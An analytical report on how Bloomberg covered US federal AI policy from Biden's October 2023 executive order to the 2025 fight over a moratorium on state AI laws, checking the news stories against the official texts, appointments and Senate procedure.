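# Bloomberg's reporting on US federal AI policy from Biden's 2023 order to Trump's AI Action Plan

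## Bloomberg's Washington newsrooms and the Biden order of October 2023

Between October 2023 and July 2025, the US government changed course on artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden had required the companies building the most powerful AI systems to report to the government on their safety. President Donald Trump set out to remove rules and speed up construction. Bloomberg, the financial news and data company, covered each step through its newsrooms at Bloomberg News, Bloomberg Government and Bloomberg Law. This report considers how closely that coverage matched the official texts and how its predictions compare with what happened later.

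Bloomberg News, founded in 1990, is the general news agency of the three. Its stories run on the Bloomberg Terminal (the data service that financial firms rent), on television and radio, and on bloomberg.com. The operation has more than 3,000 news professionals and analysts in over 120 bureaus, according to Bloomberg Media's *Our universe*. Bloomberg Government, launched in 2011, has a narrower readership, which its *About Us* page describes as government affairs and government contracting professionals (roughly, lobbyists and people who sell to federal agencies). Bloomberg Law serves law firms, corporations and government agencies. Bloomberg Government and Bloomberg Law belong to Bloomberg Industry Group, an affiliate of the parent company, and most of what they publish is behind a paywall. The group began as the Bureau of National Affairs, according to its *Shaping industries with intelligence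 and innovation*.

A story by one Bloomberg newsroom often appears under the name of another. Bloomberg also licenses its articles to other publishers. *How Bloomberg sells its content to other media* (Roush, 2015) reported customers in more than 70 countries, and Bloomberg Media now says it has them in more than 130. A reader in Oklahoma or Hong Kong can therefore find a Bloomberg story about Washington in a local paper, sometimes in an earlier version that Bloomberg's editors have since rewritten.

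The first big step in this history was an executive order. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a page about a later Trump order, defines an executive order as a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Each order has a number and cites the authority the president is using. To reach a private company, the president needs a statute that lets those officials make demands of it, so the choice of statute determines whom the order can bind and how well it would stand up in court. Preemption, a term that became important in 2025, is the overriding of state law by federal law.

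### The leaked draft

On the evening of Friday 27 October 2023, Bloomberg published Bloomberg Government's report on an unsigned draft of Biden's AI order. Bloomberg Law's copy, *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023), is first time-stamped 7:28 p.m. Washington time and was updated a little under three hours later. The draft was 111 pages long and dated 23 October. Bloomberg Government correctly expected the White House to release the order the following Monday.

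The story reported three days early that developers of powerful AI systems would have to disclose their training and testing processes to the federal government, the order's central demand on industry. It also said the order would govern federal agencies' own use of AI. Bloomberg Law shows non-subscribers only the opening paragraphs. The *South China Morning Post* ran a longer version, Bloomberg's *Biden to sign executive order*, which described the draft alongside Congress's unfinished work on its own rules and calls for action from technology executives, the national security community and advocacy groups.

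The news site Axios obtained the same 23 October draft as Bloomberg that day, but wrote a rather different story. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* led on algorithmic bias: guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, guidance on software that screens tenants, and a possible overhaul of the H-1B visa for skilled workers. Axios also quoted a sentence from the draft about "rigorous regulation", which remains in section 2(d) of the signed order. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) put the signed order at 111 pages, the same length as the draft. The shared sentence and page count suggest, though only weakly, that the White House changed little over the weekend.

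Axios got one technical point wrong when it reported that models above a certain computing power "would be considered malicious". The signed order says such a model has capabilities that somebody could use in malicious cyber activity, and the clause concerns foreign customers who rent American computing power. Bloomberg did not make this error in its opening paragraphs, but it struggled to explain why companies would have to comply.

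### The signing story

Biden began speaking in the East Room at about 2:50 p.m. on Monday 30 October. By 3:31 p.m., Bloomberg Law had posted the story as *Biden Signs Sweeping Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The trade site Data Center Knowledge reprinted a full version the next day, Bloomberg's *Biden Signs Sweeping Executive Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An insurance journal listed an earlier version by Rozen and Gardner (2023) under the same headline, and the Ponca City News, a small-town paper, ran what looks like the same text, also under that headline.

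In the reprint, Bloomberg reported that the order "requires developers to safety-test new models" and that leading developers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to submit the results to the government before releasing the models publicly. The Commerce Department would develop standards for watermarking, which embeds marks in AI-made images or sound so that people can tell where they came from. The Energy Department would guard against chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Defense and Homeland Security departments would build cyber protections, the Justice Department would set out best practices for prosecuting civil-rights violations involving AI, and immigration officials would make it easier for foreign talent to get visas.

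The reprint quotes four people on the order or its purpose: Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris, who were announcing the policy, and IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna and Microsoft's president Brad Smith, who praised it. It quotes no critics or safety researchers. Doubters were not hard to find that day. Scripps News' *Biden issues executive order to enhance government AI risk monitoring* quoted Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who had heard people raise possible First Amendment problems. Bloomberg had broken the news of the draft on Friday and had the weekend to contact other sources, though a fast story about a ceremony will rely on the people who were there.

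### Buying power and the Defense Production Act

Both Bloomberg stories explained the reporting duty by saying that Biden was using the government's position as a "top customer" of the big technology companies to make them be more transparent. The web address of the story on the legal site seems to preserve an earlier headline about testing AI tools before officials buy them.

The explanation does not fit the order's text. In section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act". The law firm Sidley, in *President Biden Signs Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described that 1950 Korean War statute as historically the main source of presidential power to commandeer or regulate private industry in support of national defense. A company that had never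 sold anything to the government would still have owed the reports if its models were big enough.

The draft of 23 October could conceivably have based the duty on something other than the Defense Production Act. That would excuse Bloomberg's story on the leak, but not its story on the signing. By then the White House had published a fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which names the Act in its first item and covers federal purchasing much further down, under government use of AI. In the official White House transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden also said he was invoking the Act and compared the step to mobilizing in wartime and developing COVID vaccines. The reprint of Bloomberg's signing story never mentions the Act.

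Baker Botts' *The Power of the Purse*, a law firm's commentary, located the order's purchasing provisions in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. It argued that this might be the most consequential language in the order, since federal buying could set standards for the industry. Bloomberg mistakenly tied that purchasing power to the duty in section 4.2. Perhaps it focused on the government as a customer because Bloomberg Government's subscribers include the contractors who would feel the effects first, though this is a guess.

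The mistake matters because the legal basis was also the order's weak point. The government can set conditions for what it buys without much controversy, but using an emergency production statute to demand information about software is bolder. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called it a significant overreach. It argued that the Act is confined to "national defense", which it reads narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and supply-chain crises. Section 4.2(a) of the order offers a partial answer, since it ties the reports to national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. A reader who believed that the government was simply acting as a large customer would not have known that the legal basis was open to dispute.

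### Which models had to be reported

Bloomberg wrote of test results on the companies' "new models" and indicated their size only by mentioning powerful tools that could threaten national security. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

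That definition is hard to apply to a model nobody has trained yet, so Biden also set a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections.

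A cluster exactly at that cutoff, training a model at its full 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

- A ten-day run performs 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations. The model stays below the threshold.
- A twelve-day run performs about 1.04 × 10²⁶. The company must report.

Real clusters do not sustain their theoretical maximum speed for days. At 40 percent of that speed, the training run would cross the reporting threshold after about 29 days. A model trained mainly on DNA, at full speed on the same machines, would cross its lower threshold in under 17 minutes.

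So a new model from Google or Microsoft could fall outside the interim rule if the company had trained it with less computing power. The fact sheet gives no number either. It refers to any foundation model that poses a "serious risk", so a reporter on deadline could not have determined from it which models were covered. Many reporters were relying on it. Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023), for example, appeared before Biden signed the order and took its details from the fact sheet.

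### What companies owed, and when

Section 4.2 required companies to report three kinds of information about a model above the threshold. The first was their training activities, "ongoing or planned", and how they protected the training process from sophisticated threats. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how they guarded them. The third was the results of red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Friday leak story, which mentioned "training and testing processes", was closer to the text on this point than Monday's story, which mentioned only the tests.

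The section also did not plainly order companies to test. The reporting requirement was due after 90 days, in late January 2024, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days, until late July, to write guidance on red-teaming. Between those dates, companies owed the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to send. The White House fact sheet described the requirement as covering "all red-team safety tests", and the privacy group EPIC repeated the phrase in *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say?* The Axios headline used the more accurate word "some".

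Contrary to Bloomberg's claim, section 4.2 did not require companies to report results before public release. They had to report "on an ongoing basis", and nothing in the section made a launch wait for a report or for the government's approval. The closest language is in section 2(a), a statement of principles, where Biden set agencies the policy aim of finding ways to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". In one respect the reporting duty started earlier than Bloomberg suggested, because a company had to disclose planned training, perhaps months before there was a model to release.

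This simplification came from the White House. After describing the reporting duty, the fact sheet says the measures will make systems safe "before companies make them public". Biden went further in his speech, saying that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used" and share "rigorous independent test results", according to the White House transcript. Section 4.2 requires neither proof of safety nor an independent tester. Michigan Public (2023), a public radio station, also told its audience that companies would have to share results before release, so Bloomberg's simplification was not unusual. But unlike most of its competitors, Bloomberg Government had held a full draft since Friday.

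Bloomberg also described some of the agencies' tasks as broader than they were in the order, though in these cases it mostly attributed the descriptions to Biden. He said he would direct the Energy Department to "make sure" that AI systems posed no chemical, biological or nuclear risks. The White House text directs the department to develop tools and test environments for evaluating such dangers, along with guardrails to reduce them. Bloomberg listed cyber protections for Defense and Homeland Security, which in section 4.3(b) are pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in the government's own software.

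The gap between Biden's description of the order and its text is widest on watermarking. Section 4.5 gives the Commerce Department 240 days to submit a report on existing methods of labeling and detecting AI-made content, and on standards that might be developed. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, a section-by-section summary, explain that the White House budget office would then use the report to guide agencies in labeling the content they publish. Biden told his audience that thanks to the order, "you can tell whether it's real". Bloomberg printed the line without adding that the section put no labeling duty on the companies making the tools.

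The order's size helps explain the shortcuts. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions assigned to over 50 federal bodies, too many for an 800-word news story to cover. The reporting duty, though, was the part that directly bound the companies Bloomberg's readers own and work for, and the administration followed through on it. Three months after the signing, AP's *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety* reported that the government was about to put the requirement into effect under the Defense Production Act. In October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed, on schedule, every action due in the first year. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

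## The Sacks appointment and the end of the Biden order, December 2024 to January 2025

On 5 December 2024, about six weeks before he revoked the Biden order, Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that the venture capitalist David Sacks would guide the new administration's policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) described the position as newly created and took it as a sign that Trump meant to boost both industries. Sacks would become the public face of the order's replacement.

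### Sacks and his terms of employment

Sacks, then 52, had been chief operating officer of PayPal, the payments company whose founders included Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He later started Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion, and in 2017 he founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He has invested in Musk's companies, including SpaceX. Bloomberg also reported that Sacks had co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024, where tickets cost $300,000 each, and that he was close to the incoming vice president, JD Vance.

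Sacks did not give up his firm, Craft, and a spokeswoman for the firm said he was staying. He had said on his podcast that a "key man" clause in Craft's legal agreements would probably rule out a full-time government job. Such clauses typically let a fund's investors halt new deals if a named partner steps away. Trump could still hire him as a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve up to 130 days a year, with or without pay. Bloomberg reported that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. Conflict-of-interest rules would still require him to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings.

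Without the disclosure, outsiders would struggle to check the recusal. Many AI policy decisions could affect some technology investment, so a reader who does not know what Sacks owned cannot tell which meetings he should have left. Bloomberg reported every fact needed to see this problem but did not state it, and it quoted only Trump and Sacks, not an ethics lawyer. It also gave more space to crypto than to AI, and it repeated its doubtful claim from October 2023 that Biden's order required safety tests.

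Five days later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024) reported that Sacks, as a White House adviser, "has no legal authority", which the first story had not mentioned. He could advise the president and press agencies to act, but he could not issue or cancel a rule himself. The second story was more useful to a lobbyist deciding whom to call, and the January 2025 order confirmed its account. Sacks held the post until March 2026.

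### Kratsios and the science office

On 22 December 2024 Trump picked Michael Kratsios, who was less famous than Sacks, for a more conventional government job, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Kratsios explained in the Milken Institute interview *AI's Horizon* that the United States has no department of science or technology, so OSTP coordinates the many agencies that share the work. Its staff call the relevant agencies to a meeting, settle their conflicts and agree on a policy. When the White House calls a meeting, he said, usually "everyone shows up". This too is mostly a power to convene, but a full-time director with teams for AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy can use it often.

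Trump also named Kratsios assistant to the president for science and technology. Unlike the directorship, this post does not need Senate confirmation, according to *Trump Announces Appointments to Science Team*, a notice from COSSA, an association of social science groups. Kratsios could therefore start advising before the Senate voted. The American Institute of Physics profile *Michael Kratsios* dates his directorship from 25 March 2025. As a nominee for a Senate-confirmed office, he had to file a public financial disclosure, which Bloomberg reported Sacks could skip.

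Kratsios had worked at Thiel Capital, an investment firm, before serving as US chief technology officer and as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering in Trump's first term. He then became managing director of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems.

Bloomberg's *Trump Makes Crypto and Defense Picks for His Second-Term Team* (2024) described Michael Kratsios's previous White House and Pentagon jobs only as "lower technology-related posts". It reported that he had been helping to staff the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's project to shrink the federal government. It listed OSTP and the president's outside council of science advisers (PCAST) among "crypto policy roles", though neither is one. The article mentions AI only in the name of Scale AI, and even Sacks appears as the "crypto czar". A reader looking for who would run AI policy could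 easily have overlooked Kratsios, who would co-write it.

Other newsrooms also had trouble describing the working relationship between Sacks and Kratsios. Axios (2024) reported that Kratsios would advise Sacks. Mathews (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Trump's tech and science policy chief* that Sacks reported to Kratsios, then corrected this in April 2025 to say that the two worked closely together but Sacks did not report to Kratsios. Bloomberg avoided ranking them, but reported that PCAST would answer to Sacks, who planned to split his time between the White House and Silicon Valley.

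### What the revocation stopped

Trump canceled the Biden order on his first day back in office, as part of a long list of revocations. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal code, places the revocation at section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which would be the 59th item in a list lettered from (a).

Bloomberg's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) is time-stamped 8:30 p.m. on 20 January in Washington, or 21 January in universal time. Its central claim is that the move "immediately halts the implementation of key safety and transparency requirements for AI developers". This is true of the requirement that mattered most to those developers, submitting safety-test results. The privacy professionals' association IAPP also reported that this requirement ended on 20 January, as did proposed rulemaking under the order. The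 Defense Production Act remained law, but no presidential order now required the Commerce Department to use it to collect the test results.

Agencies had already carried out much of the rest of the order by publishing reports, issuing guidance and setting up councils. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP that the finished items would probably stay in place unless agencies moved to replace them. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that the repeal had left it uncertain whether existing and pending requirements would stay in effect. For three days, agency officials could not be sure which of the previous year's instructions still applied, although companies could be fairly sure they no longer had to give the government their test results.

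The White House budget office's directives on federal AI use, for example, outlived the order. According to Fortune (2025), they required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public, or else stop using them. Trump did not cancel the directives on 20 January, but three days later he told the budget office to revise them within 60 days, by 24 March.

"Immediately halts" is therefore accurate about AI developers, the group Bloomberg named, but would be wrong about the order as a whole. Bloomberg's story didn't mention that most of the work the order assigned was already complete, although the Biden White House had announced this in October 2024. The story carefully said only that the order had "prompted" the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that wrote voluntary guidelines. But this comes two sentences after "immediately halts", and a hurried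 reader might have wrongly assumed that the institute closed that night.

The story, written on the evening of the inauguration, quotes nobody. Bloomberg expected Trump to take a more hands-off approach, with some continuity on competition with China and on energy for data centers. Cameron Kerry of Brookings told IAPP something similar, adding that much of Biden's order resembled Trump's own first-term orders on trustworthy government AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked in Biden's OSTP, was more pessimistic. He expected companies to feel free to pause safety measures, and called the industry's promise to govern itself "a live experiment".

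### "Careful balance" and "Just build"

The next day, Davalos and Ghaffary wrote in *Trump pushes to make US an AI superpower, with fewer guardrails* that the Biden administration had "struck a careful balance" between staying ahead of China and addressing AI's risks, while Trump's message in his first 24 hours was "Just build." Bloomberg time-stamped the story 1:59 a.m. universal time on 22 January, which was still Tuesday evening in Washington.

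The phrases "just build" and "careful balance" are the reporters' own. "Just build" is a fair summary of the day Trump joined the heads of SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle to announce a data-center venture worth $100 billion initially and perhaps $500 billion eventually. "Careful balance" is more contestable, though the reporters state it as fact. The 2024 Republican platform had accused the Biden order of hindering innovation, in a line Bloomberg quoted in December, and the Mercatus Center had attacked the order's legal basis.

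Later details in the story also make the contrast less clear. A week earlier, Biden had signed an order to lease federal land for AI data centers, with an emphasis on clean energy. Asked on Tuesday whether he would rescind it, Trump answered "no, I wouldn't do that". So Biden had also been promoting data-center construction, and Trump at first kept that part of his program. Counsel Stack records that Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. In the same article, Joseph Majkut of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had predicted that Trump would relax the clean-energy terms, which was closer to what happened than Trump's own answer.

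Davalos and Ghaffary quoted a wider range of people than Bloomberg had at Biden's signing in 2023. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, told them that Trump was setting the country up for "short-term gain but long-term pain". He was outnumbered by three executives who spoke warmly of the new administration from Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sarah Friar of OpenAI and Ruth Porat of Alphabet. All three worked for companies that stood to gain from lighter rules.

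Bloomberg also quoted a fourth executive, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who told Trump in an open letter, "You have the right team in place". That team included Kratsios, who had worked for Wang as managing director. Bloomberg had reported Kratsios's job at Scale AI a month earlier but did not mention it here, though it was relevant to Wang's praise.

The reporters also suggested that the strategy might depend partly on Musk, who had invested in AI while warning that it could threaten human existence. That was a reasonable guess in the week of the inauguration, but Trump gave Musk no part in the work when he assigned it two days later.

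### Who had to write the new plan

On Thursday 23 January Trump signed the January 2025 order. Woodhouse, Davalos and Metz reported in *Trump calls for US dominance in AI with new executive order* that he had called for "an interagency group" to develop a new policy within six months. They quoted Sacks's remark at the signing about making America "the world capital in artificial intelligence", and mentioned a crypto working group "also led by Sacks". The word "also" implies that Sacks was in charge of the AI work.

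The official text, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives a different picture. Section 4 assigns the plan jointly to three White House officials:

- the assistant to the president for science and technology, who was Kratsios
- the special advisor for AI and crypto, who was Sacks
- the assistant to the president for national security affairs, usually called the national security adviser

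The three presidential aides had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit the plan, in coordination with the president's economic and domestic policy assistants, the budget director and any agency heads they considered relevant. "Interagency group" is a loose name for the three, since none of them needed to run an agency. Fortune's description, a small group of White House tech and science officials, was more accurate, though it left out national security.

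The order gave Kratsios more duties than it gave Sacks. Under section 4, Kratsios and the national security adviser decided which agencies were relevant, and Sacks had no formal say. The budget office had to consult Kratsios when revising its directives on federal AI use. If an agency could not undo a Biden-era action immediately, Kratsios and the agency head were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed. Bloomberg's story does not mention Kratsios. These duties don't show who had more influence with the president, and Sacks, who spoke at the signing, may well have had more than the text gave him. But the plan was a joint assignment. Kratsios told his Milken Institute audience that Trump had asked "me and David Sachs and National Security Advisor" for it (the transcript misspells Sacks).

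Bloomberg also left out Section 5, which dealt with the uncertainty the revocation had created. In it, Trump told the same three officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that might conflict with the new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as the law allowed, or propose doing so. Sacks could help identify the conflicting actions, but only agency heads could undo them, as Bloomberg Government had explained in December.

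Mintz thought the order had clarified the fate of the earlier work, which seems a little generous. The order set up a procedure for deciding and named only the two budget-office memoranda as certain to come up for revision. Still, its treatment of the earlier work had the most immediate consequences for agencies and their contractors. Woodhouse and colleagues instead devoted five of their twelve paragraphs to the SoftBank venture, including Musk's public quarrel with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over whether the venture's backers had the money.

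### The AI Safety Institute after the order

The AI Safety Institute survived the review but was renamed. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, the federal standards institute. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". That promise was odd, since Bloomberg had described the institute's guidelines as voluntary.

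The center's new tasks departed less from Biden's policy than Lutnick's language did. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which overlap heavily with those in Biden's order. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

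In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI, renamed for the second time, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word the same as those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

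The center's leadership changed more than its mission. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the center six months earlier. If that account is right, the official whom Bloomberg had listed under crypto policy in December 2024 was now helping to run what remained of Biden's safety institute.

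By November 2026 the center still had no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would influence the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

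The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why the center's reports on AI safety had stopped. NIST's pages support this for tests of individual models, since the latest assessment on the center's page is of a Chinese model released in June 2026. The center continued to publish guidance. In early December, NIST was inviting comments, until 22 February 2027, on the center's draft advice for measuring how much AI systems add to what their users can do.

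## The attempt to block state AI laws in the tax bill, May to July 2025

Congress had passed no broad AI law, and state legislatures had made their own rules on deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and similar harms. In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. Senate Republicans rewrote the provision repeatedly in June, and the Senate struck it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

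### How budget reconciliation works

Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-seat Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents refuse to let debate end. A special procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, so the Republicans, with 53 seats, needed no Democratic votes for Trump's bill.

In return, the Byrd Rule bars such a bill from including provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to another policy aim, according to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the chamber's rules, reviews the text for violations. A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws is hard to fit within the rule because it neither raises nor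 spends federal money.

### The House ban and Bloomberg's prediction

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its draft late on Sunday 11 May. Its key sentence, quoted by Zweifel-Keegan, an analyst at the privacy association IAPP, would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The ban covered laws already in force as well as future ones. The House passed the bill with the ban included on 22 May, according to *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

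Bloomberg reported the draft on Monday 12 May, according to *House Committee Aims to Ban States From Regulating AI*, a summary by the payments news site PYMNTS. Two trade publications reprinted the story in full, Insurance Journal as *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025) and Accounting Today as *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. Bloomberg described the ban accurately. To show how active the states were, it cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count of at least 550 AI bills introduced that year in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico.

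Bloomberg also wrote that the language was "unlikely" to meet the bar for inclusion in the tax bill because the Senate requires such provisions to be primarily fiscal. The story named no expert for this judgment, but Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, later wrote that the House's blanket ban would probably have violated the Byrd Rule.

### The link to broadband money

Senate Republicans got around the problem by keeping the ban's aim but turning it into a condition on federal funding, which is more recognizably a budget provision. The text they released on 5 June made money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) conditional on a ten-year moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a document from the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. BEAD is a $42.45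 billion federal fund for extending internet access.

The parliamentarian accepted the new version over the weekend of 21–22 June. Bloomberg Tax's *Senate Keeps Ban on State AI Rules in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) called this a "surprise decision". The headline was premature, because no senator had yet voted on the ban. The opening sentence said more cautiously that the provision would remain in the bill "for now". PYMNTS's *Ban on State AI Regulations Can Remain in ‘Big Beautiful Bill’* reported that Bloomberg also expected Democrats and some Republicans to challenge the ban on the Senate floor, which they did.

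The May prediction was less accurate. Most readers would have taken it to mean that Senate procedure would probably block the ban, which was wrong. Read literally, the prediction may have been correct, because it was about the wording of the House draft, which the Senate replaced. But Bloomberg had explained the obstacle without mentioning that senators could rewrite the text to get past it.

### Which money was at stake

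Ted Cruz of Texas, the Senate Commerce chairman, released another version on 25 June and called the ban a "temporary pause". He said it would bind only states that took a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell replied that the text still held the $42 billion "hostage", according to The Sun (Malaysia).

Whether states could realistically refuse the ban depended on how much money they would lose. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a legislature could turn down to keep its AI laws. The full program is about $849 million per state.

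The Center for American Progress traced the ambiguity to the words "this section". Cruz's text would have added the new conditions to the law that created the whole broadband program. One clause would have withheld money "made available to carry out this section" from any state that broke the moratorium, and another would have let the Commerce Department take back money it had already awarded. A state that didn't want money from the new fund could therefore still have lost its share of the original $42.45 billion, most of which had not yet reached the states.

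The think tank opposed the ban in any form, but the parliamentarian seems to have had a similar worry. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Parliamentarian Raises Doubts About Provision Banning State AI Rules*, Bloomberg reported on 26 June, citing unnamed sources, that she had advised Cruz to rewrite the provision because it might break Senate rules. The report held up a day later, when Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the provision if its conditions applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

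Cruz's side released a corrected draft the same day, but some lawyers still doubted that its wording was precise enough. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), listed the effect on existing broadband money as a remaining problem as of the afternoon of 30 June.

### The lobbying campaign

Bloomberg's most detailed account of the politics was *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), by Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq, which Bloomberg Government published on 25 June. It described a campaign on social media and in the Capitol. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, urged Republicans on X to keep the ban, calling it "absolutely critical". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared posts in its favor. Big companies mostly left the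 lobbying to trade groups such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, which sent people to Capitol Hill that week to persuade Republicans.

Birnbaum and Seddiq called the ban's inclusion in the bill "a stunning demonstration" of the industry's influence. They also reported that at least four Republican senators had expressed reservations in interviews. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had vowed to strip the ban out. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to be able "to innovate", and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long". The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, opposed the ban, as did officials in all 50 states.

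Axios calculated that four Republican votes would be enough to pass the amendment removing the ban if every Democrat supported it. Bloomberg had found nearly that many Republicans with reservations, although reservations did not guarantee votes and Johnson objected only to the ban's length. The Texas Tribune (2025) also listed Rand Paul of Kentucky among the strongest opponents. Bloomberg's headline nevertheless focused on the industry's clout.

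The story also left out the condition on broadband funding. It described the ban in both the House bill and the Senate draft as one that "would block states from enforcing AI laws". That was true of the House bill, but the Senate draft let a state keep enforcing its laws if it gave up federal funds. Bloomberg's 22 June story had mentioned this condition.

Birnbaum and Seddiq also reported that Cruz had changed the text so that states could still pass "tech-neutral laws", such as general consumer protection or intellectual property laws, even where those laws affected AI. A law against fraud, for example, would apply whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. But the exemption offered little protection to the many new state laws that targeted AI specifically.

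### A patchwork of rules, or none

Supporters argued mainly that a different set of rules in every state would be expensive and confusing. Insurance Journal's reprint of the May story quotes Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who told Congress in April that companies could not afford "a patchwork of 50 different state standards". Meta had told the White House that state rules would raise its compliance costs. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worried that Congress had limited "legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead.

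Others cited competition with foreign rivals. Lutnick said the ban was needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries", and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said leading in AI required "a light touch" from government.

The cost argument is plausible, but Bloomberg's stories in May, on 25 June and on 1 July contain no estimate of the cost. The figure of 550 bills doesn't measure cost either, because it counts proposals, many of which never become law. Bloomberg reported that states had enacted "dozens" of laws in recent years. The 550 figure fits Obernolte's concern about what the states might do next better than it fits a complaint about existing burdens.

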